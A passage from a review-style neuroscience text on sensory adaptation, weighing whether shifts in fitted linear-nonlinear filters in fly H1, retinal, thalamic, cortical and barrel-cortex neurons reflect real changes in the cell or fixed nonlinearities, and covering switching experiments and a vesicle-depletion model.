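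For H1, the information peaked at λ = 1, the cell's actual curve. The noise changed little as the researchers stretched the curve, so the peak came almost entirely from the variety of firing rates. To test steeper curves, the researchers had to guess how the cell would respond beyond the velocities in the experiment. They assumed that the rate levelled off, and checked that a continued straight-line rise gave a similar answer.

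This is good evidence that H1's gain suits its inputs, at least among curves of the same shape. The test did not cover curves of other shapes, which might carry more information, and it does not identify a mechanism. The calculation uses only the measured curve, the noise and the distribution of velocities, so any system with the same curve and noise would give the same peak, even a motion detector with fixed parameters. The time course is more informative about the mechanism. When the researchers switched the variance of the fast stimulus, H1's response took several seconds to change.

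### Gain and timing in the retina

Neurons involved in vision, hearing and touch adjust to the variance of their inputs (Garvert and Gollisch, 2013). In the vertebrate retina, higher contrast typically lowers gain and speeds up the response. Kim and Rieke saw both effects without fitting a model. They dimmed the light for 50 milliseconds while it flickered at either 8% or 24% contrast. In three cells, the same dimming produced a smaller current at high contrast, and the current peaked sooner.

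The size of the change depends on the type of cell. In the salamander retina, Kim and Rieke found that gain and timing both changed more in OFF cells, which respond to dimming, than in ON cells, which respond to brightening. Cells that respond to both dimming and brightening fell in between.

Chander and Chichilnisky compared macaque and salamander ganglion cells in *Adaptation to Temporal Contrast in Primate and Salamander Retina* (2001). *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* cites their work as evidence that the timing of OFF cells also changes more in primates. But during prolonged high-contrast flicker, firing in the most responsive macaque cells declined by only about 20%, much less than in the salamander.

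Differences between cell types may partly reflect the stimuli. Bipolar cells carry signals from the photoreceptors towards the ganglion cells. In one salamander study, OFF bipolar cells shortened their integration time by 8% at high contrast, but ON bipolar cells did not change. However, flickering noise with frequencies up to 30 Hz contains a lot of flicker that photoreceptors are too slow to follow. They respond to it as if it were steady light, so the contrast that reaches later cells is lower than the contrast on the screen. Perhaps the ON cells would also change if the stimulus drove them harder, as goldfish cone photoreceptors did. The cones seemed not to adapt to 30 Hz noise, but their timing changed with contrast when experimenters concentrated the flicker at frequencies the cones could follow.

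### Magnocellular and parvocellular cells

Signals from the retina reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus. In primates, its magnocellular layers receive input from parasol ganglion cells, and its parvocellular layers from the smaller midget ganglion cells. Raghavan, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Contrast and Luminance Gain Control in the Macaque’s Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, compared 26 magnocellular and 41 parvocellular cells in anaesthetized macaques. They showed the animals striped patterns that drifted at gradually increasing speed, so the light at each point flickered at rates rising from 0.5 Hz to 32 or 40 Hz. They repeated this at several contrasts and three light levels.

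They dealt with the gain ambiguity by fixing the output curve in advance. At each light level, they estimated the curve's threshold from the cell's firing in response to a blank screen and used the same curve for every contrast, so any effect of contrast had to appear in the filter.

As contrast rose, the responses of magnocellular cells to slow flicker levelled off, while their responses to fast flicker continued to grow roughly in proportion. The filter therefore changed shape, much as it did in Kim and Rieke's cells. A ceiling on the firing rate cannot fully explain this, because responses to slow flicker levelled off even though they were weaker than responses to flicker at the cells' preferred frequency. Between 42% and 73% of magnocellular cells showed a significant effect, depending on the light level, compared with 10–20% of parvocellular cells.

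Raising the light level had a different effect, increasing the response to fast flicker in both types of cell. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied one tuning curve for light level by another for contrast, and this predicted the responses about as well as fitting each condition separately. The two effects were therefore largely independent over the range they tested.

They found no significant difference between ON and OFF cells. They point out that Chander and Chichilnisky recorded from cells much further from the centre of gaze and used white noise.

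Solomon, Peirce and colleagues (2004), in *Profound Contrast Adaptation Early in the Visual Pathway*, studied slower effects in the same part of the thalamus. They showed macaques a high-contrast drifting pattern for at least 30 seconds and interrupted it every few seconds with a half-second test pattern. They fitted the size of the response R at each contrast c with

R = Rmax cⁿ / (c₅₀ⁿ + cⁿ)

where Rmax is the largest response, n sets the steepness, and c₅₀ is the contrast that gives half the largest response. A higher c₅₀ means that the cell is less sensitive. In magnocellular cells, c₅₀ rose from 0.12 to 0.31. If n is 2, for example, the response to a contrast of 0.12 falls from 50% of the maximum to 13%, while the response to full contrast falls only from 99% to 91%.

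Parvocellular cells changed much less, and the five cells in the sample with strong input from blue-sensitive cones changed even less. For three magnocellular cells, Solomon and colleagues could also record the signals arriving from the retina. These signals already showed most of the cells' loss of sensitivity, so the effect appears to begin in the retina.

Solomon and colleagues describe the slow effect as a loss of gain with no change in timing, but their modelling suggests that much of it may not be a loss of gain. A cell can also become less responsive because its baseline has fallen relative to the threshold for firing. Suppose a cell fires only when its driving signal is above 0, and a weak pattern makes that signal swing between 5 and 15 around a baseline of 10. If the baseline falls to −5, the same pattern makes the signal swing between −10 and 0, and the cell stops firing. It seems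 to have lost its sensitivity to weak patterns, even though each unit of contrast moves the signal as much as before. In an LN model, this shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope or the filter.

When Solomon and colleagues allowed only the baseline to change, their model explained about 90% of the variance in responses to weak patterns. Allowing the gain to change as well did not improve this fit, and over the full range of contrasts it improved the fit in only 7 of 22 cells. A change in gain cannot be ruled out, however, because magnocellular cells fired so little after the high-contrast pattern that their baseline was hard to estimate.

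Contrast may also affect parvocellular cells, because it can change the responses of the midget cells that supply them. In recordings from midget cells, Appleby and Manookin (2019), *Neural sensitization improves encoding fidelity in the primate retina*, found that a fine striped pattern left firing unchanged afterwards, as earlier studies had reported. After a coarse pattern with stripes ten times as wide, most of the cells fired more than before. Large flickering spots also made midget cells more sensitive to low contrast for about 0.4 seconds, whereas parasol cells became less sensitive.

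Appleby and Manookin also fitted LN models to responses to a flickering spot. By this measure, gain was lower at high contrast in both midget and parasol cells. In midget cells, a large spot also shifted the curve sideways at low contrast, so that a weaker stimulus produced the same firing rate. Solomon and colleagues tested each cell mainly with stripes of its preferred width, and Raghavan and colleagues used stripes close to that width. Such stripes probably do little to engage a mechanism more than ten times as wide as the centre of a midget cell's receptive field.

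### The centre of gaze in visual cortex

Most work on contrast and receptive fields in the primary visual cortex has used cells that respond to parts of the scene away from the centre of gaze. Greene, Bartolo Orozco and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast adaptation in the receptive field structure of foveal V1 neurons*, recorded from 33 units that respond to the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. They showed awake macaques noise that varied in both brightness and colour, and tracked the animals' eyes to work out exactly where the stimulus fell on the retina. The brightness contrast was as high as the display allowed in one condition and about a tenth of that in the other.

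The filters kept largely the same structure in space, time and colour, but the brightness filter was larger at low contrast. By the usual conventions, this is mainly a change in gain. Average firing rose by about a third, from 12.4 to 16.7 spikes per second, when brightness contrast increased tenfold. Greene and colleagues call this clear evidence of contrast adaptation.

The firing rates are weaker evidence than that if adaptation means a change in the cell's internal state. A fixed cell whose response levels off would also fire only slightly more at high contrast, and a regression filter fitted to it would be larger at low contrast, as in the earlier example of a cell with a ceiling of 20 spikes per second. Some of the firing may also have come from the colour noise, which was not reduced along with the brightness contrast. The filters' stable structure is harder to dismiss, and it contrasts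 with the timing changes that Raghavan and colleagues found in magnocellular cells. Showing that the gain itself changed would require the output curves at the two contrasts to match after stretching, with a difference in filter size left over.

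## Checking whether a cell with fixed rules would show the same shift

Even when the estimates are sound and gain has been cleanly separated from shape, a shift in the measured filter does not prove that the cell changed. If a cell follows more complicated rules than the LN model fitted to it, its measured filter can shift while those rules stay fixed, even if the estimator makes no error. The simulated LN cells described earlier reveal only estimation errors, so the next step is to simulate a fixed cell with more complicated rules.

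### Why the fit depends on where the stimuli fall

With Gaussian stimuli, the regression weight on an input is the average slope of the response with respect to that input over all the stimuli shown. In a nonlinear cell the slope varies across stimuli, so the weight depends on which stimuli are shown.

Suppose a cell computes

r = sgn(a) + b

where r is the firing rate relative to the cell's average, and sgn(a) is +1 when a is positive and −1 when it is negative. The inputs a and b are independent Gaussian signals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The weight on b is always 1. The weight on a is E[a sgn(a)]/σ², which is the average size of a divided by its variance. The average size of a Gaussian signal is 0.80σ, so the weight is 0.80/σ.

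At σ = 0.4 the fitted weights are about (2, 1), and at σ = 1.6 they are about (0.5, 1). The cell seems to switch from relying mainly on a to relying mainly on b, although none of its parameters has changed. Scaled to unit length, the filters are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), so the shape has changed as well as the gain. This happens because sgn(a) jumps by 2 at zero, however large a is, so a steep line fits it best when a is usually small and a shallow line fits it best when a is usually large.

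Neither more data nor a better estimator would remove this shift, because no single filter describes the cell. If a cell like this had hundreds of inputs and the stimuli were Gaussian, every fitted filter would be a mixture of the same two patterns. So if each new ensemble produced a filter containing a new pattern, two fixed filters could not explain the shift.

### A motion detector with constant parameters

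In *Adaptation without parameter change*, Borst, Flanagin and Sompolinsky (2005) applied this kind of reasoning to H1, the fly neuron whose response curve stretches with the range of velocities. H1 collects signals from an array of small motion detectors. In the standard model, the Reichardt detector, each detector multiplies the delayed signal from one point in the image by the current signal from a neighbouring point. It also does this with the two points swapped, and subtracts the second product from the first. The result is positive for motion in one direction and negative for motion in the other.

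The detector responds to light, and its output is not proportional to velocity. For a pattern of smooth stripes, the summed output of many detectors is proportional to sin(2πd/λ), where d is the distance the pattern moved during the delay and λ is the width of one light-dark cycle. If a cycle is 20 degrees wide, increasing d from 1 to 2 degrees raises the output from 0.31 to 0.59, but increasing it from 5 to 6 degrees lowers the output from 1 to 0.95, and from 9 to 10 degrees lowers it from 0.31 to 0. The larger the velocity fluctuations, the more often the detector is in a range where extra motion adds nothing to the output or lowers it, so the average slope of output against velocity falls.

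Larger fluctuations also shorten the detector's memory. In a simple version of the model, the detector has a spread of delays, and the weight on a delay of s is proportional to e^(−s/τ), where τ is a time constant. If the velocity fluctuates much faster than τ, the average slope with respect to the velocity at a time u in the past is proportional to

[1/(1 + qτ)] e^(−u(1/τ + q))

where q is proportional to the variance of the velocity. As q grows, the first factor lowers the peak of the filter and the second makes the filter fade sooner. Older velocities lose their influence because the pattern has moved so unpredictably since then that their effect on the output is almost as often negative as positive.

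The table gives an example with τ = 50 milliseconds and qτ = 0.1 at the lowest variance. The last column shows a cell that rescales perfectly, whose gain is proportional to 1/σ.

| Standard deviation of velocity (relative) | Peak of detector's filter | Time constant of detector's filter | Peak with perfect rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 45 ms | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 36 ms | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 19 ms | 0.23 |
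| 8 | 0.14 | 7 ms | 0.11 |

Borst and colleagues found that a detector with constant parameters reproduced both the drop in H1's gain as the variance increased and the time course of H1's response. The gain of such a detector also adjusts quickly when the variance changes, because it depends only on motion within the detector's short memory. A fast change in gain is therefore not evidence that the cell's parameters have changed.

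### Scaling from many inputs

Borst and colleagues attribute the effect to two general properties, a nonlinear response and a stimulus with many correlated dimensions. H1's response at any moment depends on the velocity at many earlier moments. When an experimenter plots the response against one of these velocities, or against one filtered version of them, the others act as a background that grows with the plotted value.

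A cell with the fixed rule r = sgn(a + b) can appear to adapt perfectly to contrast if the experimenter knows only about a. For a given value of a, the average response is the probability that b is greater than −a minus the probability that it is smaller. This depends only on a/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of b. At σ = 0.4, an input of a = 0.4 gives an average response of 0.68. At σ = 1.6, the same input gives 0.20, and it takes a = 1.6 to reach 0.68. The curve therefore rescales perfectly with the standard deviation, as an efficient code would require. Plotted against a + b, the response is the same step at both contrasts.

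Correlations between the inputs change the slope but not this scaling. If a and b have a correlation of 0.6, the curve is twice as steep as when they are independent.

### Telling a fixed detector from optimal rescaling

The fixed detector and optimal rescaling differ at low variance. With optimal rescaling, a cell's gain would keep rising as σ fell, in proportion to 1/σ. The detector's gain levels off because small movements keep it in the steep, nearly straight part of the sine curve. In the table, successive doublings of σ lower the detector's peak by 21%, 46% and 65%, whereas rescaling would halve it each time. An experimenter who tested only the middle of this range could easily mistake one for the other.

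The detector's gain should also depend on the correlation time of the stimulus, which is how long the velocity tends to stay similar. If H1 matched its gain only to the standard deviation σ, changing the correlation time at fixed σ would not change the gain.

Borst and colleagues do not claim to explain everything about H1, and their account leaves out slower effects, such as the drift in firing rate over seconds after a switch in variance. It also has trouble explaining the slow experiment of Brenner and colleagues, in which the velocity changed over about a second. The velocity would be almost constant over the memory of a detector that lasts tens of milliseconds, so the detector's response would follow the same curve in both ensembles, but the width of H1's curve changed.

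In a follow-up by the same group, *Adaptation and information transmission in fly motion detection* (2007), Safran, Flanagin and colleagues examined which parts of the detector actually change. They estimated the detector's parameters separately for each variance. One time constant, that of a filter that removes slow changes from the signal, shortened as the velocity fluctuations grew. This helped make H1's response briefer but contributed little to the change in gain. H1 therefore seems to combine apparent adaptation of its gain with some real adaptation of its timing.

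Newer recordings make it harder to argue that H1 follows purely fixed rules. In *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation*, Edelson, Setayeshgar and colleagues (2025) varied the contrast of a moving pattern from moment to moment. In each half-hour block they drew the contrasts from a different range, with upper limits between 0.15 and 0.90. They then compared H1's velocity filter at moments when the contrast was 0.25. The filter was smaller in blocks with a wider range of contrasts, even though the velocities had the same statistics in every block.

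A cell with fixed rules could produce some of this shift if its memory were long enough to include earlier, higher contrasts. In the main experiments, the contrast had a correlation time of half a second, while the filter was only about 50 milliseconds wide. Edelson and colleagues also found that the effect persisted for correlation times of up to 15 seconds. With a correlation time that long, the contrast barely changes within a second, so a cell with a fixed rule and a short memory should have had nearly the same filter in every block. The differences between H1's filters lay mostly along a single pattern, so filters built from a few shared patterns are also compatible with real adaptation.

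### Model neurons that normalize contrast

Similar results come from the lateral geniculate nucleus. Gaudry and Reinagel (2007) compared recorded cells with a model that could not adapt in *Benefits of contrast normalization demonstrated in neurons and model cells*. Gaudry gives a longer account of the work in her thesis, *Effects of non-linear processing on information transfer in the lateral geniculate nucleus* (2006), written under her earlier name, Denning.

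The recordings came from 41 cells in anaesthetized cats that watched a uniform flickering light at contrasts of 100%, 33% and 11%. The researchers scaled the filters to the same height and measured gain as the steepness of the output curve. They summarized the change with an index,

κ = (G_low/G_high − 1) / (C_high/C_low − 1)

where C is contrast, G is gain, and the labels refer to the lower and higher of two contrasts. If gain stays the same, κ is 0. If gain rises by the same factor as contrast falls, κ is 1. The average was about 0.5, but some cells were close to 0 and others close to 1.

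The model filters the stimulus, and the cell fires whenever the filtered signal, which includes noise, rises through a threshold. After each spike, the model subtracts from the signal an amount that fades over tens of milliseconds, which makes another spike less likely. Each model cell kept the same parameters at every contrast. One model cell had gains of 0.054, 0.079 and 0.100 at high, medium and low contrast. This effect was weak, with a κ of 0.11 between the highest and lowest contrasts, but with other parameters κ ranged from about 0 to about 1, as it did in the recorded cells.

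The subtraction after each spike causes much of the change. At high contrast, the filtered stimulus has tall peaks. The model fires early in a peak, and the subtraction then keeps it below threshold for much of the rest, so a peak twice as tall does not produce twice as many spikes. At low contrast, the peaks are small and seldom trigger repeated firing. In Denning's example, when the filtered stimulus was in the same range at both contrasts, the probability of a spike was 0.082 at low contrast and 0.067 at high contrast. An LN model has no term for recent spikes, so this difference appears as a change in its curve.

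Noise weakens the effect because it makes the output curve shallower, especially at low contrast, where the noise is large compared with the signal. The gain at low contrast then falls towards the gain at high contrast, which reduces κ. The amount of noise influenced κ more than any other parameter did.

The model's fitted filters also peaked earlier and became shorter at high contrast. Because the model fires as its signal rises through the threshold, its spikes depend on how fast the filtered stimulus is rising as well as on how large it is. Earlier peaks at high contrast, which Kim and Rieke observed in the retina, therefore don't prove that a cell's own filter has changed. After a switch in contrast, the model's firing rate overshot for up to about a tenth of a second, but the model showed none of the slower changes seen in real cells.

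This is good evidence that fixed rules are sufficient for contrast normalization. It is weaker evidence that the recorded cells work this way, because Denning built the model cells from combinations of plausible parameters and did not fit one to each recorded cell. The model and recorded populations cover the same range, but nobody checked whether a particular cell's noise and recovery after spikes predict its own κ. The populations also differed in that model cells whose spike times stayed precise at low contrast retained more information about the stimulus, while the recorded cells showed no significant relationship between precision and information retained.

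### What one filter can do

Hong and colleagues worked out mathematically which changes in gain a fixed cell can show. They considered a neuron that receives a noisy electric current with a mean of I and a variance of σ². If one filter and one fixed curve determine its firing, its average rate f obeys

∂f/∂(σ²) = [1/(2E²)] ∂²f/∂I²

where E is the sum of the filter's weights. Physicists use an equation of the same form to describe how heat spreads. Noise blurs the curve relating firing rate to mean current, raising the rate where the curve bends upwards and lowering it where the curve bends downwards.

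With this constraint, researchers who know E and have measured the curve at one noise level can predict it at every other level. Hong and colleagues compared this prediction with two versions of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the ion currents behind a spike. The usual version roughly matched the prediction. The other version, which had less sodium conductance and more potassium conductance, did not match it, because its firing rate kept rising with the noise even though its curve bent mostly downwards. Both versions had constant parameters, so the failure of a one-filter model does not prove adaptation.

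The measured filters of a fixed cell can change in more ways if the cell has several filters. As the variance grows, the stimuli reach new parts of the boundary between firing and silence, and the fitted filters become different combinations of the patterns that matter to the cell. The weights of sgn(a) + b shifted in this way. *Shifts in Coding Properties and Maintenance of Information Transmission during Adaptation* describes another possibility, in which one filter is suppressive. When a stimulus resembles that filter's pattern, firing falls without any change in the cell's rule.

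Hong and colleagues also looked for gain that scales with the standard deviation, σ. If firing without noise rises as a power of the current above threshold, the relative change in firing for a given change in I/σ should depend only on I/σ. This held for the usual Hodgkin–Huxley model and for a simpler spiking model, but not for the version with altered conductances. Fixed rules can therefore produce scaling but do not guarantee it. The simulations injected current directly into a neuron, and the analysis of filters used firing rates no higher than about 10 spikes per second, where earlier spikes have little effect on later ones. They therefore complement the thalamic model, in which the after-effects of spikes cause much of the shift.

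Fixed nonlinearities can also mislead researchers about where adaptation takes place. Garvert and Gollisch found that some changes in the temporal filtering of retinal ganglion cells were largest at locations where the contrast had not changed. They explained this with a simple model that has nonlinear processing at each location, and they suggest that earlier reports of local contrast adaptation should be re-examined.

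### Predicting a third ensemble

The researcher first builds a fixed model that includes the nonlinearities the cell is likely to have, such as a second filter or recovery after a spike. The researcher then fits a single set of parameters to the responses to both ensembles together, holding out part of each recording, and runs the original LN analysis on responses simulated from the fitted model. If the simulated filters shift by about as much as the real ones, in the same direction and with the same change in timing, the shift does not require a change in the cell.

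A model with enough parameters may fit two ensembles without capturing the cell's rule, so it should also predict responses to a third ensemble not used in the fitting. The best choice is an ensemble to which a fixed cell and an adapting cell would respond differently. For the sgn(a) + b cell, the researcher can keep σ at 0.4 and raise the mean of a from 0 to 1. Now a is almost always positive, so sgn(a) hardly varies and the fixed cell's fitted weight on a drops to 0.09. A cell that adapted only to the standard deviation would still have a weight of 2. Changing σ would be a poor test, because a cell that set its weight on a to 0.80/σ would give the same filters as the fixed cell. For H1, the researcher could use a very low variance or a different correlation time.

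*Functional mechanisms shaping lateral geniculate responses to artificial and natural stimuli* (2008) describes a model that combines a linear receptive field with two fast processes that respond to luminance and contrast. With parameters fitted to responses to simple stimuli, the model predicted most of the firing-rate response to complex ones. The paper calls the two processes adaptation, but the model's equations and parameters stay the same throughout.

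If the fixed model predicts responses to the third ensemble about as well as the cell's own variability allows, no change of parameters is needed to explain them, although a small one may still have occurred. If the model fails, the cell may have adapted, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong fixed model. The researcher can then refit the model with one parameter free to differ between ensembles, as Safran and colleagues did with the time constants of their detector. If the refitted model predicts held-back data well, and the freed parameter changes steadily with the stimulus statistics, that parameter is a good candidate for real adaptation.

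### Whether apparent adaptation is less real

Apparent adaptation can be just as useful to the animal as adaptation that changes a cell's internal state. In the thalamic recordings, cells with stronger contrast normalization lost less information per spike when contrast fell, and κ accounted for about 67% of the variation between cells. In the fixed model, κ accounted for 86%, so the benefit does not depend on a change of internal state. Evolution could have favoured a threshold or a recovery time because it produces useful scaling.

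The distinction matters much more for predicting individual responses or searching for a mechanism in the cell than for judging how well the cell conveys information about its current inputs.

Real adaptation is not always more useful than fixed rules. Safran and colleagues compared their adapting model of H1 with one whose time constant stayed at its unadapted value. At intermediate levels of velocity fluctuation, the model with the fixed time constant conveyed more information about the motion.

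## Following the change over time and finding what changed in the cell

If no plausible fixed model reproduces a shift, the next step is to look for a change in the cell itself. To do this, experimenters switch between two stimulus ensembles during a recording and track what happens after each switch.

### The switching experiment

A typical experiment alternates 30 seconds of high-contrast flicker with 30 seconds of low-contrast flicker, using a new random sequence each time. Aligning the responses to the switch and averaging them over many cycles cancels the responses to individual flashes and leaves the effect of the change in contrast.

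The firing rate, gain and filter can change at different speeds, so researchers have to track them separately. To measure the rate, they only have to count the spikes in each time bin. To measure the gain and filter, they pool the spikes from the same slice of every stimulus cycle and fit an LN model to them. These slices cannot be very short. A cell that fires 10 spikes per second produces one spike per cycle in a 0.1-second slice, so with one-minute cycles it takes nearly 17 hours to collect 1,000 spikes.

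Suppose a cell responds only to the last 0.2 seconds of the stimulus. Starting 0.2 seconds after the stimulus switches to a new ensemble, the cell responds only to that ensemble. If it follows a fixed rule, its average rate, gain and filter should then stay constant. If the rate is still drifting 5 seconds later, earlier stimulation must have changed something in the cell or its circuit. This argument depends on a good estimate of how long the stimulus continues to affect the cell, since a weak, slow influence that the fitted filter misses could also cause a drift.

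A fitted filter can shift within 0.2 seconds even when the cell's properties are fixed, as in Borst and colleagues' motion detector, so a shift that fast does not show whether the cell itself changed. *Automatic Adaptation to Fast Input Changes in a Time-Invariant Neural Circuit* extends this point to predictive coding, in which a circuit subtracts a prediction of its input and transmits only the error. The best filter for this depends on how noisy the input is, and a circuit with constant properties can adjust to fast changes automatically.

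### Fast and slow changes in the retina

*Adaptation of retinal processing to image contrast* (Smirnakis, Berry and colleagues, 1997) reports that retinal ganglion cells adapt to contrast over seconds, about a hundred times more slowly than they respond to light. The cells' firing rates changed two- to fivefold while the mean light level stayed the same. By the timing argument, this suggests a change of internal state, but the firing rate alone does not show whether the gain, the filter or something else changed.

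In *Fast and Slow Contrast Adaptation in Retinal Circuitry*, Baccus and Meister (2002) separated these possibilities in salamander and rabbit retinas. They alternated 30 seconds of flicker at a contrast of 0.35 with 30 seconds at 0.05 and fitted LN models to different parts of the cycle. After a switch to high contrast, the ganglion cells' filters became faster within 0.2 seconds and then stopped changing.

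Baccus and Meister measured the difference between filters using an index that is 0 when two filters are identical. In the salamander, filters from just before and soon after the switch to high contrast differed by 0.82. Filters from early and late in the high-contrast period differed by only 0.11, about the same as two separate measurements from the late period. But the cells' sensitivity dropped at the switch and kept falling for many seconds.

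They also played the same 3-second sequence early and late in the high-contrast period. A ganglion cell fired at the same moments in the sequence both times but produced fewer spikes late in the period, which is adaptation in the strict sense because the stimulus was identical.

In recordings from inside ganglion cells, the baseline voltage rose quickly after the switch, then sank by about 1 millivolt over the following seconds, in step with the firing rate. To test whether this drop was enough to explain the loss of spikes, Baccus and Meister used a steady current to lower the baseline without changing the contrast. The cell fired about 20% fewer spikes, at nearly the same times. Its filter did not change, but its output curve shifted sideways.

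The slow change in the retina therefore seems to be mainly a shift in baseline, as Solomon and colleagues' modelling suggested for magnocellular cells in the macaque thalamus.

The photoreceptors and the horizontal cells next to them did not adapt. Some bipolar cells did, as did 8 of 26 amacrine cells, which influence signals on their way from bipolar to ganglion cells. Every ganglion cell adapted. In cells whose baseline jumped at the switch, the baseline then drifted slowly back, so the slow process partly corrects a side effect of the fast one.

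### Rescaling and firing rate in flies and rats

In *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code*, Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues found a similar split in the fly neuron H1. They switched between two sets of random velocities whose standard deviations differed by a factor of five. The amplitude of the filter adjusted within 200 milliseconds. Its detailed shape settled in less than a second, more slowly after a switch to the smaller velocities. Within the first second, the response curve had almost reached its final form, rescaled to the new standard deviation.

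The firing rate showed the much longer drift mentioned earlier, which lasted longer when the switching cycle was longer. The researchers also varied the standard deviation smoothly, with cycles lasting from 2 seconds to 4 minutes. The firing rate peaked before the standard deviation, and the lead was a nearly constant fraction of the cycle. This is also evidence against a single time constant.

These results change the interpretation of Brenner and colleagues' experiment, in which H1's response took several seconds to change after a switch. The slow part was probably the firing rate. The rescaling is fast enough for a fixed rule to produce, but the drift in firing rate does seem to need a longer memory. *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila* describes the same combination in songbirds, whose auditory neurons adjust gain and filter shape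 immediately but firing rate slowly.

Rescaling creates a possible ambiguity for any neuron that receives H1's spikes. A slow movement in a narrow ensemble can have the same effect as a fast one in a wide ensemble. Fairhall and colleagues describe the response approximately as

r(t) = R[σ(t)] g(S(t)/σ(t))

where S is the velocity, σ is its standard deviation, g is the rescaled response curve and R is a slowly changing overall rate. The timing of spikes reflects relative velocity through g, while R can indicate the absolute scale.

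To test this, they played 40 different two-second sequences at both scales, switching the scale halfway through. They divided the spike train into 20-millisecond patterns and calculated how much information these patterns carried about the sequence and the scale. H1 conveyed about 1.4 bits per spike about the sequence. This information took about 100 milliseconds to recover after a switch to the larger velocities, but showed no detectable loss after a switch in the other direction. Information about the scale stayed constant throughout.

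The spikes therefore still carried information about the scale. But the test used only two scales, and telling them apart is easier than estimating a velocity range that could take any value. The drift in R could make that estimate harder, because the same average rate might follow a recent switch to one range or a long exposure to a wider one.

*Shifts in Coding Properties and Maintenance of Information Transmission during Adaptation* reports a switching experiment in the rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. The researchers moved the whiskers randomly and changed the variance of the movement every 5 seconds. The firing rates of nine neurons adapted with an average time constant of 280 milliseconds, whereas the movements that triggered spikes lasted tens of milliseconds. All nine neurons also rescaled their response curves in proportion to the standard deviation of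 the movement.

A tenth neuron neither adapted its firing rate nor rescaled. Its spikes carried only 0.53 times as much information about its main stimulus feature in the low-variance periods as in the high-variance periods, while the average ratio for the other neurons was 1.05. This suggests that firing-rate adaptation and rescaling are linked, but the evidence is a single, unusual neuron. It fired 7.5 spikes per second, compared with about 1.2 for the others, and the researchers suspected that it was an incoming fibre from the thalamus or a different type of cortical cell. Maravall, Alenda and colleagues (2013), in *Transformation of Adaptation and Gain Rescaling along the Whisker Sensory Pathway*, later found that firing rates adapt in the thalamus too, so a thalamic origin would not by itself explain the difference.

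The barrel cortex researchers also simulated a fixed cell with one excitatory and one suppressive filter. Its rate always adapted within the length of its longer filter, which supports the timing argument. Its response curve did not rescale, and they took this as evidence that rescaling in real neurons requires a change in the cell. But some fixed cells do rescale. A cell that follows the rule sgn(a + b) rescales perfectly when the experimenter knows only about a. The researchers measured the neurons' response curves 2 to 5 seconds after each switch, so the experiment does not show how quickly the neurons rescaled.

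### Why some switches take longer

In *Timescales of Inference in Visual Adaptation*, Wark, Fairhall and Rieke (2009) found that mouse retinal ganglion cells adapt more slowly when the change in the stimulus is harder to detect. They treat adaptation as statistical inference, in which evidence for a new environment has to build up before the cell should adjust.

A simple calculation shows why detectability matters. Suppose an observer receives independent Gaussian samples and must decide whether their standard deviation has changed from a known old value to a known new one. If it has, each sample adds on average

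½(r² − 1 − ln r²)

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of a change, where r is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 requires a total of 4.6. A doubling adds 0.81 per sample, so it takes about 6 samples. An increase of only 20% adds 0.038 and takes about 120.

A halving takes about 14 samples to detect, more than twice as many as a doubling. One very large fluctuation is strong evidence that the variance has risen, but small fluctuations are common at both levels. Retinal cells also adapt faster to an increase in contrast than to a decrease.

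Inference does not so easily explain why the slow changes last so long. Fairhall and colleagues estimate that H1 gets several tens of independent samples in a few seconds, enough to estimate the variance to within about 20%. The firing rate can drift for much longer than that, and Sharpee and colleagues' time constants of 42 seconds and 22 minutes in the cat cortex are longer still.

### Adaptation in synapses and in spike generation

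Kim and Rieke found evidence in the salamander that contrast changes both a ganglion cell's synaptic input and the way the cell turns that input into spikes. The changes in gain and timing described earlier were already present in the current reaching the cell, and spike generation then reduced the gain further. *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* attributes this further reduction to sodium channels, which produce the spikes and can become temporarily unavailable.

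*Contrast Adaptation in Subthreshold and Spiking Responses* (2005) compares voltage responses below the spike threshold with spiking responses in guinea pig Y-type ganglion cells. When contrast rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the gain of the subthreshold voltage response fell to 0.82 of its earlier value, while the gain measured from spikes fell to 0.61. Spike generation therefore multiplied the gain by a further 0.74. When a negative current reduced the cells' firing, the subthreshold gain fell by almost the same amount, to 0.80, so this change did not depend on the cells' own spikes.

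By these figures, spike generation contributed slightly more than the input did. However, *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* describes the contribution of spike generation as small. Some of the loss of gain between voltage and spikes may also only look like adaptation. In Gaudry and Reinagel's model of thalamic cells, fixed after-effects of each spike lowered the fitted gain at high contrast, and an LN analysis cannot distinguish this effect from that of sodium channels that take seconds to recover.

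In *Noise-driven adaptation*, Paninski, Lau and Reyes bypassed normal sensory input by injecting noisy current directly into neurons from the rat's sensorimotor cortex. The response curve still rescaled with the size of the noise, so the cell's own membrane can contribute to rescaling. The membrane's properties may not need to change for this to happen, because Hong and colleagues obtained rescaling from simulated membranes with constant parameters.

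On the input side, Rieke (2001) traced the earliest adaptation to the dendrites of bipolar cells, where they receive signals from photoreceptors. Adaptation there contributes to the fast component. Most of the change in a ganglion cell's input seems to arise later, at the terminals where bipolar cells release transmitter.

Amacrine cells inhibit these terminals, and a recent review, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, gives them a role in both fast and slow adaptation. Some adaptation does not require them, however. Baccus and Meister point out that sensitivity still changes with contrast when drugs block amacrine transmission.

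### A model of a store that runs down

Bipolar cells store transmitter in small packets called vesicles, and a busy terminal can use up its ready supply. In *Linking the Computational Structure of Variance Adaptation to Biophysical Mechanisms*, Ozuysal and Baccus (2012) developed the linear-nonlinear-kinetic (LNK) model, which shows how this depletion could produce most of the effects of contrast.

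The model begins, like an LN model, with a filter and a fixed curve. The curve cuts off much of the negative part of the filtered signal, so larger fluctuations also raise the average of its output, u(t). This output then drives a store whose contents can be resting, active or inactivated. Resting contents become active at a rate proportional to u, and active contents become inactivated at a constant rate:

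dA/dt = kₐuR − kᵢA

Here R and A are the resting and active shares of the store, and kₐ and kᵢ are constants. The cell's predicted voltage is proportional to A, plus a constant. Inactivated contents must recover before the cell can use them again. A brief increase in u can activate only what is resting, so the gain of this stage is kₐR.

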